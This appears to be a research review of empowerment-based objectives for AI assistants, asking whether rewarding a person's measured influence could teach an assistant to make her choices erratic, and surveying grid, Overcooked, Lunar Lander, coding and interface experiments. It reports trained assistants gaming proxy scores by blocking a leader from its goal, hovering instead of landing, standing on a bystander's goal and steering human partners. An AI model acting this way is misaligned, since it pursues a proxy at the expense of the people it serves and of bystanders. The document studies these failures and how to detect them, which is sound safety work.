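An assistant trained only on recordings can't experiment on anyone during training, but it may learn a strategy that it later uses on real people. If the simulated person is frozen, the estimates can still lag a little, because future states also depend on the assistant's policy, which training keeps changing.

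The word "frozen" can also be misleading. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the rule that describes human behavior stays the same, but the state can reflect what the robot did earlier, so people still adapt to the robot. Similarly, a simulated woman who follows a fixed rule such as "try the other door if this one stuck yesterday" can acquire new habits if her situation includes a memory of yesterday, and an assistant could then learn to make the door stick.

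## Simulations in which the person's behavior is fixed

Most experiments with this kind of assistant use simulated people. The researchers write or train a rule for how the simulated person acts, then keep it fixed while the assistant learns. Such experiments can show whether an assistant helps a person, gets in her way or keeps her out of certain places, but not whether it would make her more erratic.

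To see why, let d(s) be the share of her time that the person spends in state s, and let H(π | s) be the entropy of her choice there. Suppose that training the assistant changes d to d′ and her policy π to π′. The average entropy of her choices then changes by

Σ_s [d′(s) − d(s)] · H(π | s) + Σ_s d′(s) · [H(π′ | s) − H(π | s)].

The first sum measures steering, or how much more time she spends in situations where she was already undecided. The second measures how much more undecided she has become in the same situations. If the researchers freeze her policy, π′ equals π, so the second sum is zero whatever the assistant does.

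### Help for a person who does not change

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a simulated leader to fetch an apple on a small grid while the assistant moved at random. They then fixed the leader's behavior and trained the assistant to increase the leader's choice. In their Door scenario, the apple lay behind a door that stayed open only while the assistant stood on a switch. Assistants that measured choice many steps ahead and gave enough weight to future scores learned to stand on the switch, and the leader got the apple. Assistants that measured choice only a few steps ahead and gave future scores little weight (a low discount factor) learned nothing useful, and the leader failed to get the apple.

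The foraging game required closer cooperation, because two players had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The researchers trained a pair of players, froze one player's behavior and made it the leader, then trained a new partner from scratch with the leader's immediate choice as the partner's only reward. The leader collected about as much as it did with a partner trained on the leader's own reward, and far more than it did with a random partner.

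They also checked whether immediate choice correlates with success. In foraging, the leader's immediate choice averaged 19.1% of its maximum with a random partner, and its normalized reward was 4.0%. With a cooperative partner, these figures were 55.3% and 94.3%. In tag, immediate choice was 26.9% when the leader did badly and 56.7% when it did well, with average rewards of −7.55 and −2.11. A cooperative partner raises both immediate choice and reward, so the correlation doesn't show that more choice produced the reward.

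With five possible actions, the maximum entropy is 2.32 bits, so the leader's average entropy in foraging was about 0.44 bits with one partner and 1.28 bits with the other. The leader was the same frozen network in both cases, so its way of deciding did not change and the entire difference comes from the situations it was in. Someone who saw only the averages could easily and wrongly conclude that a person had become nearly three times as unpredictable.

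A high score didn't require erratic behavior either, because it only meant that several actions had similar values. The researchers switched off exploration when they evaluated the trained partners, so the leader presumably took its highest-valued action every time.

In tag, three assistants trained on immediate choice learned to shield the leader from its pursuers, who caught it less often than when the assistants trained on the leader's actual reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that immediate choice was easier to learn from because it gives a reward at every step, whereas the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. The leader could not observe the assistants, so they could not have swayed it with signals even if its policy had been free to change.

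In another of their experiments, which involved no movement, an assistant handed out three kinds of resource to two simulated consumers, each of whom wanted only two. The consumers failed in 33.6% of their attempts to consume something when the assistant gave out resources at random, and in 8.1% when it trained on their preferences. Assistants that trained on choice did about as well. When choice was measured one step ahead, the failure rate was 7.9% with entropic choice, which uses the consumers' probabilities, and 8.2% with discrete choice, which only counts reachable states. The standard deviations were about 18 percentage points, so the experiment shows no difference between the two measures.

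*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested effective empowerment in larger settings. The first was a grid in which the assistant moves blocks out of a person's way. With two blocks, the contrastive method, ESR, learned more slowly than AvE but eventually did as well. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did clearly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Two methods that infer goals or rewards also failed on all but the easiest grid.

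Simulations in which the person's behavior is fixed are a favorable test for effective empowerment because the assistant can't raise the score by making her habits more varied. If blocks surround her, her actions change nothing and the score is near zero. To raise it, the assistant has to free her or lead her to places where her choices have more effect.

The second setting was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate recorded play (behavioral cloning). The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

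| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR did best in every kitchen, but the other trained assistants were weak baselines. The random assistant beat AvE in all three kitchens, and it beat reward inference by a wide margin in Cramped Room. ESR's reward was 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant's.

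In one example from Coordination Ring, the ESR assistant waited for the person to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another. A second pot was already nearly full, and finishing it might have produced a meal sooner. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant was maximizing the effect of the person's actions by following her lead.

The simulated cook imitates recorded players, so it would keep choosing as they did however the assistant treated it. Myers and colleagues write that they will also study a person who updates their policy alongside the assistant, but neither their main results nor their appendices include such a run. The appendices include a plot of estimated mutual information during training, which soon becomes positive and stays positive, but they don't report the entropy of the person's actions separately. Readers therefore can't tell from the plot how much of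 the score came from freeing the person and how much came from leading them into situations where their actions were less predictable.

Du and colleagues tested AvE in Lunar Lander with several deliberately flawed pilots. One pilot, which gave a wrong command 30% of the time, landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that also received the empowerment bonus. Adding the bonus to the ordinary copilot also raised the success rate of a pilot that did nothing (from 5.9% to 9.7%) and of one that steered toward the target without using the main engine (from 2.8% to 10.8%). It made little difference for a pilot that kept repeating its last command (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

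AvE calculates its bonus from random trajectories, so the copilot gained nothing from the error-prone pilot's mistakes themselves, and it learned to make the lander steadier. Under effective empowerment, wrong commands would count as choices whenever the lander carried them out. The experiment did not train a second copilot on effective empowerment with the same pilot, which would show whether this difference matters.

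### Keeping a person away from her goal

In Franzmeyer and colleagues' Dead End scenario, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The leader needed no help, so the assistant could only stay out of the way or block the entrance. With a high discount factor, the assistant moved to a distant square when its look-ahead was long, but stood at the entrance and kept the leader out when its look-ahead was short. Each setup produced the same outcome in all ten runs.

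The assistant blocked the leader because the measure counted only nearby options and later scores affected the assistant's choices. A position in the corridor has few neighboring squares, so it gets a low score. With a discount factor of 0.7, a score three steps ahead counts for 34% of a present one, so the assistant has reason to keep the leader out. With a discount factor of 0.1, the same score counts for only 0.1%.

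The assistant kept the leader where measured choice was high, although the leader's own goal was elsewhere. This is direct evidence that an assistant can learn to steer. The leader's policy was frozen, so the result is not evidence that the assistant changed how the leader decides.

The researchers also repeated the grid experiments, training the leader and the assistant together from scratch instead of freezing the leader. The outcomes were the same in every case, including the blocked corridor. But the researchers report only whether the assistant opened the door or blocked the corridor, not the leader's action probabilities, so a leader that had become more erratic could have produced the same results. The training settings fixed the rate of random exploration at one action in ten, so the assistant could not have raised that part of the leader's randomness.

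The Dead End results also don't show that policy-dependent scores cause the blocking. Discrete and entropic choice led to the same behavior, although discrete choice ignores how often the leader takes each path. AvE's score doesn't use observed habits, yet its assistant also blocked the corridor when it looked three to twelve steps ahead. It stayed out of the way only when it looked one or two steps ahead. In the Door scenario, the AvE assistant opened the door only with a look-ahead of two to five steps. Two steps was therefore the only setting at which it passed both tests, and a designer who didn't know the leader's goal would have had no obvious reason to pick it.

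The lander experiments contain a similar failure. Du and colleagues tried weights for the empowerment bonus from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, and in some cases it prevented landing altogether. A lander can reach many positions from the air but no others once it has landed, so they kept an ordinary reward for landing. Dead End is like another example they give, in which the goal is inside a tunnel and a person can reach it only by giving up other options.

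The hovering comes from rewarding open options in general. Policy dependence cannot be the cause, because the bonus is the spread of ten random trajectories and would be the same for any pilot in the same position. Switching to capacity or effective empowerment would not remove the problem, because the pilot's commands no longer affect anything after landing, so those scores would also drop to zero.

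Approximating empowerment can also cause failures that don't come from the person's habits. In the grid with movable blocks, AvE's success rate fell by one percentage point when it used the variance of final positions instead of a count of end states, because the assistant occasionally blocked the goal.

To attribute a failure to policy dependence, researchers would need to compare two assistants in the same environment that differ only in whether the score uses the person's observed action probabilities. The comparison between discrete and entropic choice comes closest, and there was no difference between them in the grids. But the grids had only a few possible outcomes, and with a frozen leader the assistants could differ only in where they kept the leader, so the result is weak evidence about people whose habits can change.

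### Losses for a bystander

Steering can also affect someone the assistant isn't trying to help. Yang and colleagues placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable blocks. The user and the bystander each followed a path-planning algorithm to a goal and got a new goal after reaching it. The researchers trained assistants either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its average empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

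The table shows how often this happened. Each row covers 100 randomly generated layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained on goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighboring blocks | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighboring blocks | 56% | 61% |
| Move any block from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any block and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27–96% covers both kinds of assistant. For assistants whose objective is empowerment, the range is 27–56%, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite. The 96% came from goal-inferring assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so an assistant using it has less reason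 to freeze the bystander.

The rates measure how often the bystander lost empowerment, not how much. If any drop counts, an assistant equally likely to help or harm the bystander would score about 50%, so an assistant with a rate of 27% could still leave most bystanders better off than a random one does. The individual cases are clearer evidence of harm. In one layout, an assistant trained on empowerment could push blocks but not pull them, and it ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a block trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left it in place because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

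Yang and colleagues calculate empowerment as if everyone, including the user, moved at random. People's real routes affect which positions the algorithm evaluates, but not the score at a given position. The losses therefore come from the bystander's position and the assistant's changes to the surroundings, so these experiments do not isolate policy dependence either.

In a further test, the assistant maximized the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, this objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect on it in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward.

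Yang and colleagues describe the fixed policies as a simplification and acknowledge that real people may adapt to repeated disempowerment. The effect on their choices is unclear. A bystander who keeps finding the assistant on her goal might try many different routes, which would make her actions more varied, or give up and stay where she is, which would make them more predictable. The path-planning algorithm can find a way around a block, but it doesn't give up after being blocked repeatedly.

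### How a simulation could detect destabilization

To detect destabilization, a simulation would need a simulated person who learns from the robot's past behavior, as people do in Heitzig and Potham's human model. For example, the woman in the hallway could update her estimate of each door after every trip. A fixed exploration rate should not determine how random she can become.

Researchers would then have to compare her choices in the same situations before and after training. They could set aside test states, such as "in the hallway, both doors working, dry weather", and read her action probabilities in each directly from the simulation. This isolates the second sum in the formula at the start of this section. The test states would have to include her memory of recent events only where the researchers want to hold it constant. If every test fixed her memory completely, the results would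 miss any habit stored in it.

People's habits also change without interference, so the researchers would need comparison groups. One group of identical learners could work with a random assistant, another with an assistant trained on capacity, and a third with one trained on effective empowerment. If choices in the test states became more random only in the third group, that would suggest policy dependence. If the second and third groups changed equally, the cause would more likely be something both assistants do, such as opening new routes.

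More varied choices could still be good for her, so the simulation should also record whether she gets what she wants. Its designers know her goal at every moment, so they can calculate goal revelation and goal-blind influence separately. The simulated people of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can't be used for this as they are, because their goal-blind influence is zero by design. A useful test needs simulated people who make mistakes and whose error rate can change with experience. Measuring capacity in the test states would show whether her options had also changed.

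Suppose the woman always wants the left room, and training reduces how often she chooses the left door from 99% to 90%. Her effective empowerment rises from 0.081 to 0.469 bits, while capacity stays at one bit and her success rate falls from 99% to 90%. Goal revelation stays at zero because her goal never varies, so all of the added influence is goal-blind. Together, these four measures would distinguish harmful randomness from a newly useful door.

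Measuring whether she has become easier to influence requires a separate test. High mutual information between the robot's actions and hers could mean either that the robot sways her or that it has learned to anticipate her actions. The researchers could instead choose the robot's hints at random during the test and measure how often she follows them. They should vary the delay between hint and choice, because a hint from a minute ago may no longer appear in the recorded state. Repeating the test after removing the assistant for a while would show whether the change in her lasts.

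## Studies with real people and with partners that adapt

Real people can change while an assistant trains or works with them, unlike the simulated people in most experiments. A direct test of whether rewarding effective empowerment makes people erratic would train an assistant on it alongside people who adapt, then check whether their choices had become more random in the same situations. No such experiment appears to have been published. Researchers have used empowerment scores with real people, and they have trained agents that changed how a partner behaved, but they have not reported whether an empowerment score made anyone less predictable.

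### How a coding assistant learns where to stop

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* trained a coding assistant with a method called Empower. The assistant suggests the next piece of a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects it and goes on writing. Choosing how much to suggest is hard because a long suggestion often contains a wrong guess about what the programmer wants.

Empower sets the length by how predictable the text is. The researchers take a finished program, cut it at a random point, and use a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) after the cut. They keep the longest continuation for which

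−log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁, …, ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ) < η.

Here ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ is the text before the cut, π̂ is the language model's probability, and η is a threshold. The whole continuation must have a probability above 2^(−η). The researchers then fine-tune the assistant to write exactly that continuation and stop.

In the simulations η was 0.32, so a continuation needed a combined probability of at least 80%. Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 30%. The first four have a combined probability of 90%, and the fifth would lower it to 27%, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. Because the combined probability shrinks with every token, the assistant also stops in long stretches that contain no real decision. If every token had a probability of 99%, it would stop after 22 tokens.

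The study with real programmers used η = 4, which lowers the limit to about 6%. The assistant would then also write the fifth token, although the language model assigned it a probability of only 30%. The threshold therefore strongly affects what counts as a decision point, and the researchers chose this value because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

Here, the upper limit on effective empowerment described earlier is the entropy of the programmer's next token. The researchers estimate this entropy from a single example, as the negative log probability of the token that came next. If a token is predictable, the programmer gives up little measured influence by letting the assistant write it. Letting the assistant write an unpredictable token doesn't necessarily give up much more, because the token may start a new algorithm or just name a variable, but the assistant stops before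 it in both cases.

An estimate based on a single example can also miss a decision. If programmers choose one option nine times in ten, the entropy of the choice is 0.47 bits, but the common option scores only 0.15. Because that score is below the η of 0.32, an assistant trained on programs that contain the common option would learn to keep writing instead of leaving the choice to the programmer.

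The language model that supplies the probabilities isn't given the problem the program is meant to solve, so some of its uncertainty is about the programmer's aim. This helps the method, because the assistant tends to stop where the next step depends on what the programmer is trying to do.

### Results with simulated and real programmers

The researchers first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with a second language model acting as the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own, for at most 50 rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

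| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Fine-tuned on the next 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
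| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Empower did best in every row. Its lead over the best alternative ranges from 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, to 11. It also led when the researchers discounted each success by how much the programmer had to read and write.

In its original abstract, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. That figure matches one row of the table, where the success rate was 28.2% with Empower and 9.7% with the baseline. Averaged over the three assistant models, the improvement over the same baseline is 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

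Eighteen people then tried the assistant in a code editor. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in a random order hidden from the researcher. One assistant was trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

Fourteen of the 18 people (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant (p = 0.015 one-sided, 0.031 two-sided). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24). People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. They later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with Empower and 12.91 with the other assistant, 26% fewer with Empower.

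Suggestion length may explain part of the difference in deletions. Empower's suggestions averaged 43.6 characters and the other assistant's 82.2, so people had less to delete from Empower's. If the accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% from the other assistant. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted about 17 from Empower and 21 from the other.

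The study is good evidence that people liked an assistant that made fewer and shorter suggestions. It can't show whether they liked it because it stopped at decision points, since it didn't include an assistant whose suggestions were equally short but stopped at arbitrary points. In the simulations, Empower did do better than assistants with short suggestions.

The editor logged every character people typed, so the researchers could have compared how predictable people's own text was with each assistant, but they report only acceptances and deletions. Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret, because each person worked on the same problem three times and had no final session without an assistant.

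### Handing over a decision and creating one

Empower's training gives the assistant little chance to learn how to confuse a programmer. The training data consisted of a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 problems, so it contained no suggestions or reactions to them. The assistant learns by imitating selected stretches of this text and gets no reward for what a programmer does afterwards, so it would gain nothing by confusing people.

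Empower changes which decisions the programmer faces. Suppose someone writes ten tokens, nine with an entropy of 0.05 bits each and one with an entropy of 2 bits. The average is 0.245 bits per token. If the assistant writes the nine predictable tokens, the programmer's average rises to 2 bits, about eight times as much. But the programmer hasn't become more erratic, and would make the same choices as before at every point in the program.

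If an assistant created uncertainty, for example by renaming a function so that the programmer no longer knew which one to call, it would raise the entropy at one of the nine predictable points. Averaging entropy over everything the programmer types can't distinguish this from a helpful handover, but comparing entropy at the same point in the same program could.

Any assistant may still affect the people who use it, and there is some evidence that people become more predictable when they use writing tools. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) and *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022) both cite research by Arnold and colleagues, who found that people write shorter and more predictable text when they type with suggestions. The 2023 paper also cites evidence that people use more standard phrases when they write with a language model.

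This is the opposite of making people erratic, but it could cause a different problem for Empower. If developers retrained the assistant on programs people wrote with its help, more of that text might be predictable enough to pass the threshold. The next version would then write longer stretches and leave people fewer decisions. This is a deduction from the method, and no one appears to have tested it.

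### An agent that learned influence from recordings

Empower's training data protects programmers mainly because it contains no reactions. Training on recordings does not rule out influence in general. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents for the cooking game Overcooked entirely on recordings of pairs of people playing together, then had the agents play with ten people.

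In one task, a soup earned double the reward if the human partner delivered it. In a game the researchers describe, the agent put a plate on the counter near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate to influence a partner like this, but some players had put plates down and others had picked up plates lying nearby. Reinforcement learning can combine these separate actions because it assigns value to any situation from which recorded behavior leads to a reward.

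In another task, tomato soup earned double. The agent blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. It determined when to stop by estimating the partner's current strategy from the last few moments of play.

Rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps of these games than in the first 100. The researchers also paired their agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions. The agent that tracked strategies did better than the others with real people, but only about as well as them with the scripted partner, so its advantage probably came from people changing what they did.

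Hong and colleagues report rewards and example games but not how predictable the partners were. The agent tried to move people from one strategy to another, which could make them more or less predictable. If someone switches from always fetching onions to always fetching tomatoes, the entropy of their choices is zero before and after. If they go from fetching onions 70% of the time to fetching tomatoes 90% of the time, the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.47 bits. Because the agent's reward came from soup, it had no incentive to make its partners erratic.

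The recordings showed people reacting to each other, and the agent gained from what its partner did later. Empower's training has neither feature. Training an assistant on similar recordings to maximize effective empowerment would have both, so the assistant could in principle learn to unsettle people in the same way this agent learned to redirect them.

### Training an assistant while people use it

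Du and colleagues first trained their Lunar Lander copilot for 500 games with a simulated pilot, then continued training it as each of 20 people played 50 games with it. Each person also played 50 games with a copilot trained without the empowerment bonus. People landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001).

They also rated the copilot with the bonus higher for making parts of the task easier. Their ratings for having enough control were 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that the lander was steadier with the bonus but responded less to commands to go left or right.

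People could adapt to this copilot while it learned to raise an empowerment score. However, the score was calculated from random simulated actions, so the copilot could not raise it by making anyone's commands more random. The study shows that live training can help people, but it doesn't test a score that depends on their habits.

Reddy and colleagues came closer to a direct test in *First Contact*. Their score uses the commands that people actually give. People adapted while an algorithm adjusted the interface to raise the score.

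The score includes the penalty described earlier for commands that look random in a given situation. Reddy and colleagues expect people to give such commands when an interface is unintuitive, because they are confused, are short of time or have to try several commands to find the right one.

With the penalty alone, an interface could bring the noise to zero by frustrating people until they always sent the same command. The formula therefore also rewards the overall variety of commands. The researchers thus anticipated that an interface might score well by changing how people behave, but they guarded against too little variety. They did not discuss the risk of too much variety, which arises because the rest of the score cancels the penalty for noise.

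#### How well the score predicted success

The researchers first applied the score to about 540,000 time steps of data from four earlier studies, in which people used their eyes to type or control a simulated robot arm, or used a keyboard to play Lunar Lander. In four of the five tasks, people did better with interfaces that had higher scores. The average rank correlation between scores and performance was 0.43.

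In one set of lander games, the correlation was strongly negative at first. The assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it later in the game. The correlation became positive when the researchers instead measured a command's effect on the final state. They made this change after comparing the scores with the true rewards, so this result is weaker evidence that the score works. They acknowledge that choosing the right interval requires knowing how far ahead a person wants control.

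Twelve people then took part in a live experiment. They had to move a cursor from the center of the screen to a random target, using a mouse whose directions the interface had rotated by an unknown angle. After every ten rounds, the algorithm estimated the score and chose a new angle, up to 30 times. In less than half an hour, it found angles that people did much better with than random ones. Across people and angles, the rank correlation between the score and performance was 0.87.

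The algorithm usually settled on no rotation or on 180 degrees, which reverses the mouse. Participants could compensate for the reversal by adapting. One described imagining the opposite of what they would normally do, and found a 90-degree rotation the hardest. This is a mild real-life case of the swapped wires discussed earlier.

Participants agreed that the system improved over time, with an average rating of 5.83 out of 7, compared with 3.33 for the random interfaces. They did not feel significantly more in control than with the random interfaces (4.92 versus 4.08). In a separate test, the first author learned to play Lunar Lander with hand gestures over 200 games, and by the end could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed.

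#### Why the mouse experiment was a favorable case

At first people's cursors wandered, but after training they tended to move straight to the target, which suggests that people became less erratic as the score rose. But confusing people would have done little to raise the score, because the target changed every round and even people with perfect aim gave commands in every direction.

Suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of eight directions. The commands of someone who always aims at it have an overall entropy of three bits, and so do those of someone who moves the mouse at random. If the target were always in the same direction, perfect aim would have an entropy of zero, while random movement would still have three bits. An interface that left people moving at random would then score higher than one that let them aim perfectly. The experiment did not include a task where the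 target was always in the same direction.

It is also unclear why the score favored the easy angles. Away from the edges of the screen, the cursor's movement reveals the mouse command at any fixed angle. An exact score, at a fixed measurement precision, would therefore depend only on how varied the commands were. The researchers used a rough estimate from a network they trained for only 1,000 steps so that participants would not have to wait. Orderly movements may have been easier for such a network to learn from. If so, a more accurate estimator might not favor the same angles.

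Reddy and colleagues do not report the entropy of people's commands separately. Their experiment shows that an information score can improve an interface while people adapt to it, at least when their goals vary widely.

### Rewarding influence over partners that learn

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents directly for influencing others. All of the agents were simulated, but the partners kept learning throughout. The influencing agent compares what its partner is likely to do given the agent's actual action with what the partner would do on average across the agent's possible actions. The larger the difference, the larger the reward. On average, the reward for influencing one partner equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions:

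I(A_k; A_j | s) = H(A_j | s) − H(A_j | A_k, s),

where k is the influencing agent and j the partner. The agent therefore gains when its partner is hard to predict for someone who doesn't know what the agent did, and easy to predict for someone who does. Effective empowerment also starts from the entropy of the person's action, but it subtracts the uncertainty that remains once the later state is known, not once the assistant's action is known. These experiments therefore test influence and not empowerment.

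The researchers used two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In one run, an agent with the influence reward learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so a partner that saw it move could infer an apple was out of view. In both games, groups with influencing agents earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents.

In a second experiment, the agents could send messages. An agent's influence was above its own average in less than 10% of time steps. At those moments, messages were closely linked to what the partner did next, so someone who had seen the message could better predict the partner's action. Jaques and colleagues don't report whether the partners' actions became more or less varied overall.

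Partners that were influenced more often tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. The researchers explain that a partner learns from its own reward and can ignore useless messages, so an agent has to send useful information to keep its influence. They warn that an agent rewarded for influence through its ordinary actions might influence others in uncooperative ways, and note that an agent might get away with unreliable messages if it met each partner only once.

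The protection depends on partners finding out whether the influence helped them. Apples gave the simulated agents frequent feedback. A programmer may need months to discover that a habit picked up from an assistant is bad, and until then has little reason to resist it.

*NestRL* (2026) trains agents to anticipate how a partner will adapt to them. Each agent trains against frozen policies from the level below it, so the two can't develop private signals together. This improved coordination with adaptive partners in a version of Overcooked with several recipes, and with people in a user study. A similar setup could help test effective empowerment directly. The simulated partner responds to the assistant by a fixed rule, so researchers could calculate how random its choices were before and after it interacted with the assistant.

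### Changes that remain without the assistant

An assistant can also affect how well people perform after it stops helping. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, studied 60 people learning to race or park a car in a driving simulator. With ordinary shared control, the car follows a blend of the driver's commands and an expert program's, so drivers may mistake the program's corrections for their own skill.

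The researchers' alternative looks for situations in which a driver has the most to learn. It estimates this from the difference that assistance makes:

φ(s) = (expected reward from s with help) − (expected reward from s alone).

The difference is small where the driver needs no help and where the situation is too hard for help to matter much. The assistant steers toward situations with a high φ, while still giving weight to good driving, and helps less once the driver is there. In the best case, drivers' unassisted skill improved seven times as much as with ordinary shared control. They also had half as many collisions as people who practiced alone.

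These results support one premise of the worry, that an assistant's design can change how reliably people act. In the terms of the reward theorem, β may depend on the assistant. The change here was an improvement, and neither assistant was trained on empowerment. Srivastava and colleagues measured skill rather than predictability, though the two may be related. A driver who has learned to take the same clean line on every lap is easier to predict than one still experimenting. An assistant trained on effective empowerment could therefore lose reward by teaching people to drive well.

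## Alternative measures and safeguards, and where each fails

A replacement for effective empowerment should not reward an assistant for making a person's choices more random or introduce a worse problem. Researchers have proposed several replacements, and work on recommender systems suggests others. No published test of them appears to involve real people whose habits an assistant could change, so most of this section relies on derivation. Figures without a named source are original calculations.

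### Going back to capacity

Capacity-based empowerment does not reward the robot for making the woman's choices in the hallway more random, but it also counts influence over things nobody cares about.

In an example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hub also has a board with seven switches that do nothing except change position. At each of three steps, she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. In one setting, the robot makes the switches work and keeps the doors shut. In the other, it opens the doors and freezes the switches.

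When the switches work, she has eight distinguishable moves at each step, because she can flip any of the seven switches or leave the board as it is, and trying a shut door has the same effect as waiting. Three steps allow 8³ = 512 sequences of events, so her capacity is 9 bits. When the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. That makes 13 sequences, so her capacity is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore chooses the switches, which leaves her unable to enter any room, even though she could always get into the room she wants if the doors worked.

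Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit. The gap remains large even if she uses the switches, for example to signal which room she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that her signals could reveal at most 2 bits about her goal, far less than the 9 bits of capacity.

Effective empowerment gives the right answer here if she only pursues her goal. If the four rooms are equally likely goals, it is 2 bits with the doors open and zero with them shut, because she never touches the switches. This is the best case for using observed behavior, but the switchboard scores higher than the open doors if she spends more than about 12% of her moves flipping a random switch instead of trying her door. Someone bored with waiting in the hub could easily do that.

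Ji and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. Suppose the number of states is finite, and rewards vary independently from state to state and favor no state in advance. Then the reward a person can expect from her best pattern of behavior is at least about half her capacity in nats, on a suitable scale. The guarantee fails when only some states matter to her, as with the four rooms. Capacity can then be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. In continuous spaces, the guarantee can fail even if she cares about every region, because capacity can count futures as distinct even when they are extremely close together.

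Capacity is also hard to compute. Ji and colleagues know of no method that maximizes it at scale in continuous settings with many dimensions. The estimator that Garg and colleagues train on recordings comes closest. They tested it on simulated ants in mazes, an ant with a ball, and a robot arm moving a cube. The estimates were highest where maze corridors meet and close to the ball, and dropped sharply at the entrances of teleporters with random exits. Since nobody can calculate the true capacity in these environments, Garg and colleagues could only check that the pattern looked right. They also adapted four older estimators to recordings, and all four did worse. The best of these, a contrastive estimate of how much recorded actions influence the future, was noisy and showed only the coarser trends.

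An assistant trained on such an estimate might still gain a little from a person's erratic behavior. If the woman started trying doors at random, the recordings would cover rooms nobody had visited before, and the estimate could rise even though no new door had opened. The gain would end once the estimate accounted for those rooms, so the incentive would be much weaker than under effective empowerment.

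Garg and colleagues also warn that an agent rewarded for empowerment at every step may stay in a high-scoring place, so they base their bonus on the highest empowerment reached during a run. A similar bonus might have helped with the assistant that kept the leader out of the dead-end corridor and the copilot that hovered instead of landing. But a robot rewarded only for the peak could unlock a door, collect the reward and lock the door again without losing any of it.

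### Using habits from before the assistant arrived

Developers could record the woman's habits before the robot arrives and calculate how much influence she would have if she still followed them. Suppose the record shows that she goes left 99% of the time. Her score is zero while the right door is locked and 0.081 bits after the robot unlocks it. If she then starts choosing doors by coin toss, the score stays at 0.081 bits because the calculation ignores her new behavior.

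This removes the reward for randomness, but it also removes most of the reward for help. Unlocking the door adds a full bit of capacity, but the robot gets credit for only 8% of it. If the record shows that she never tried the right door, the robot gets no credit for unlocking it. She formed her old habits while the door was locked, so a score based on them undervalues the repair that would help her most. The score at that state also doesn't change if she later learns to use the door.

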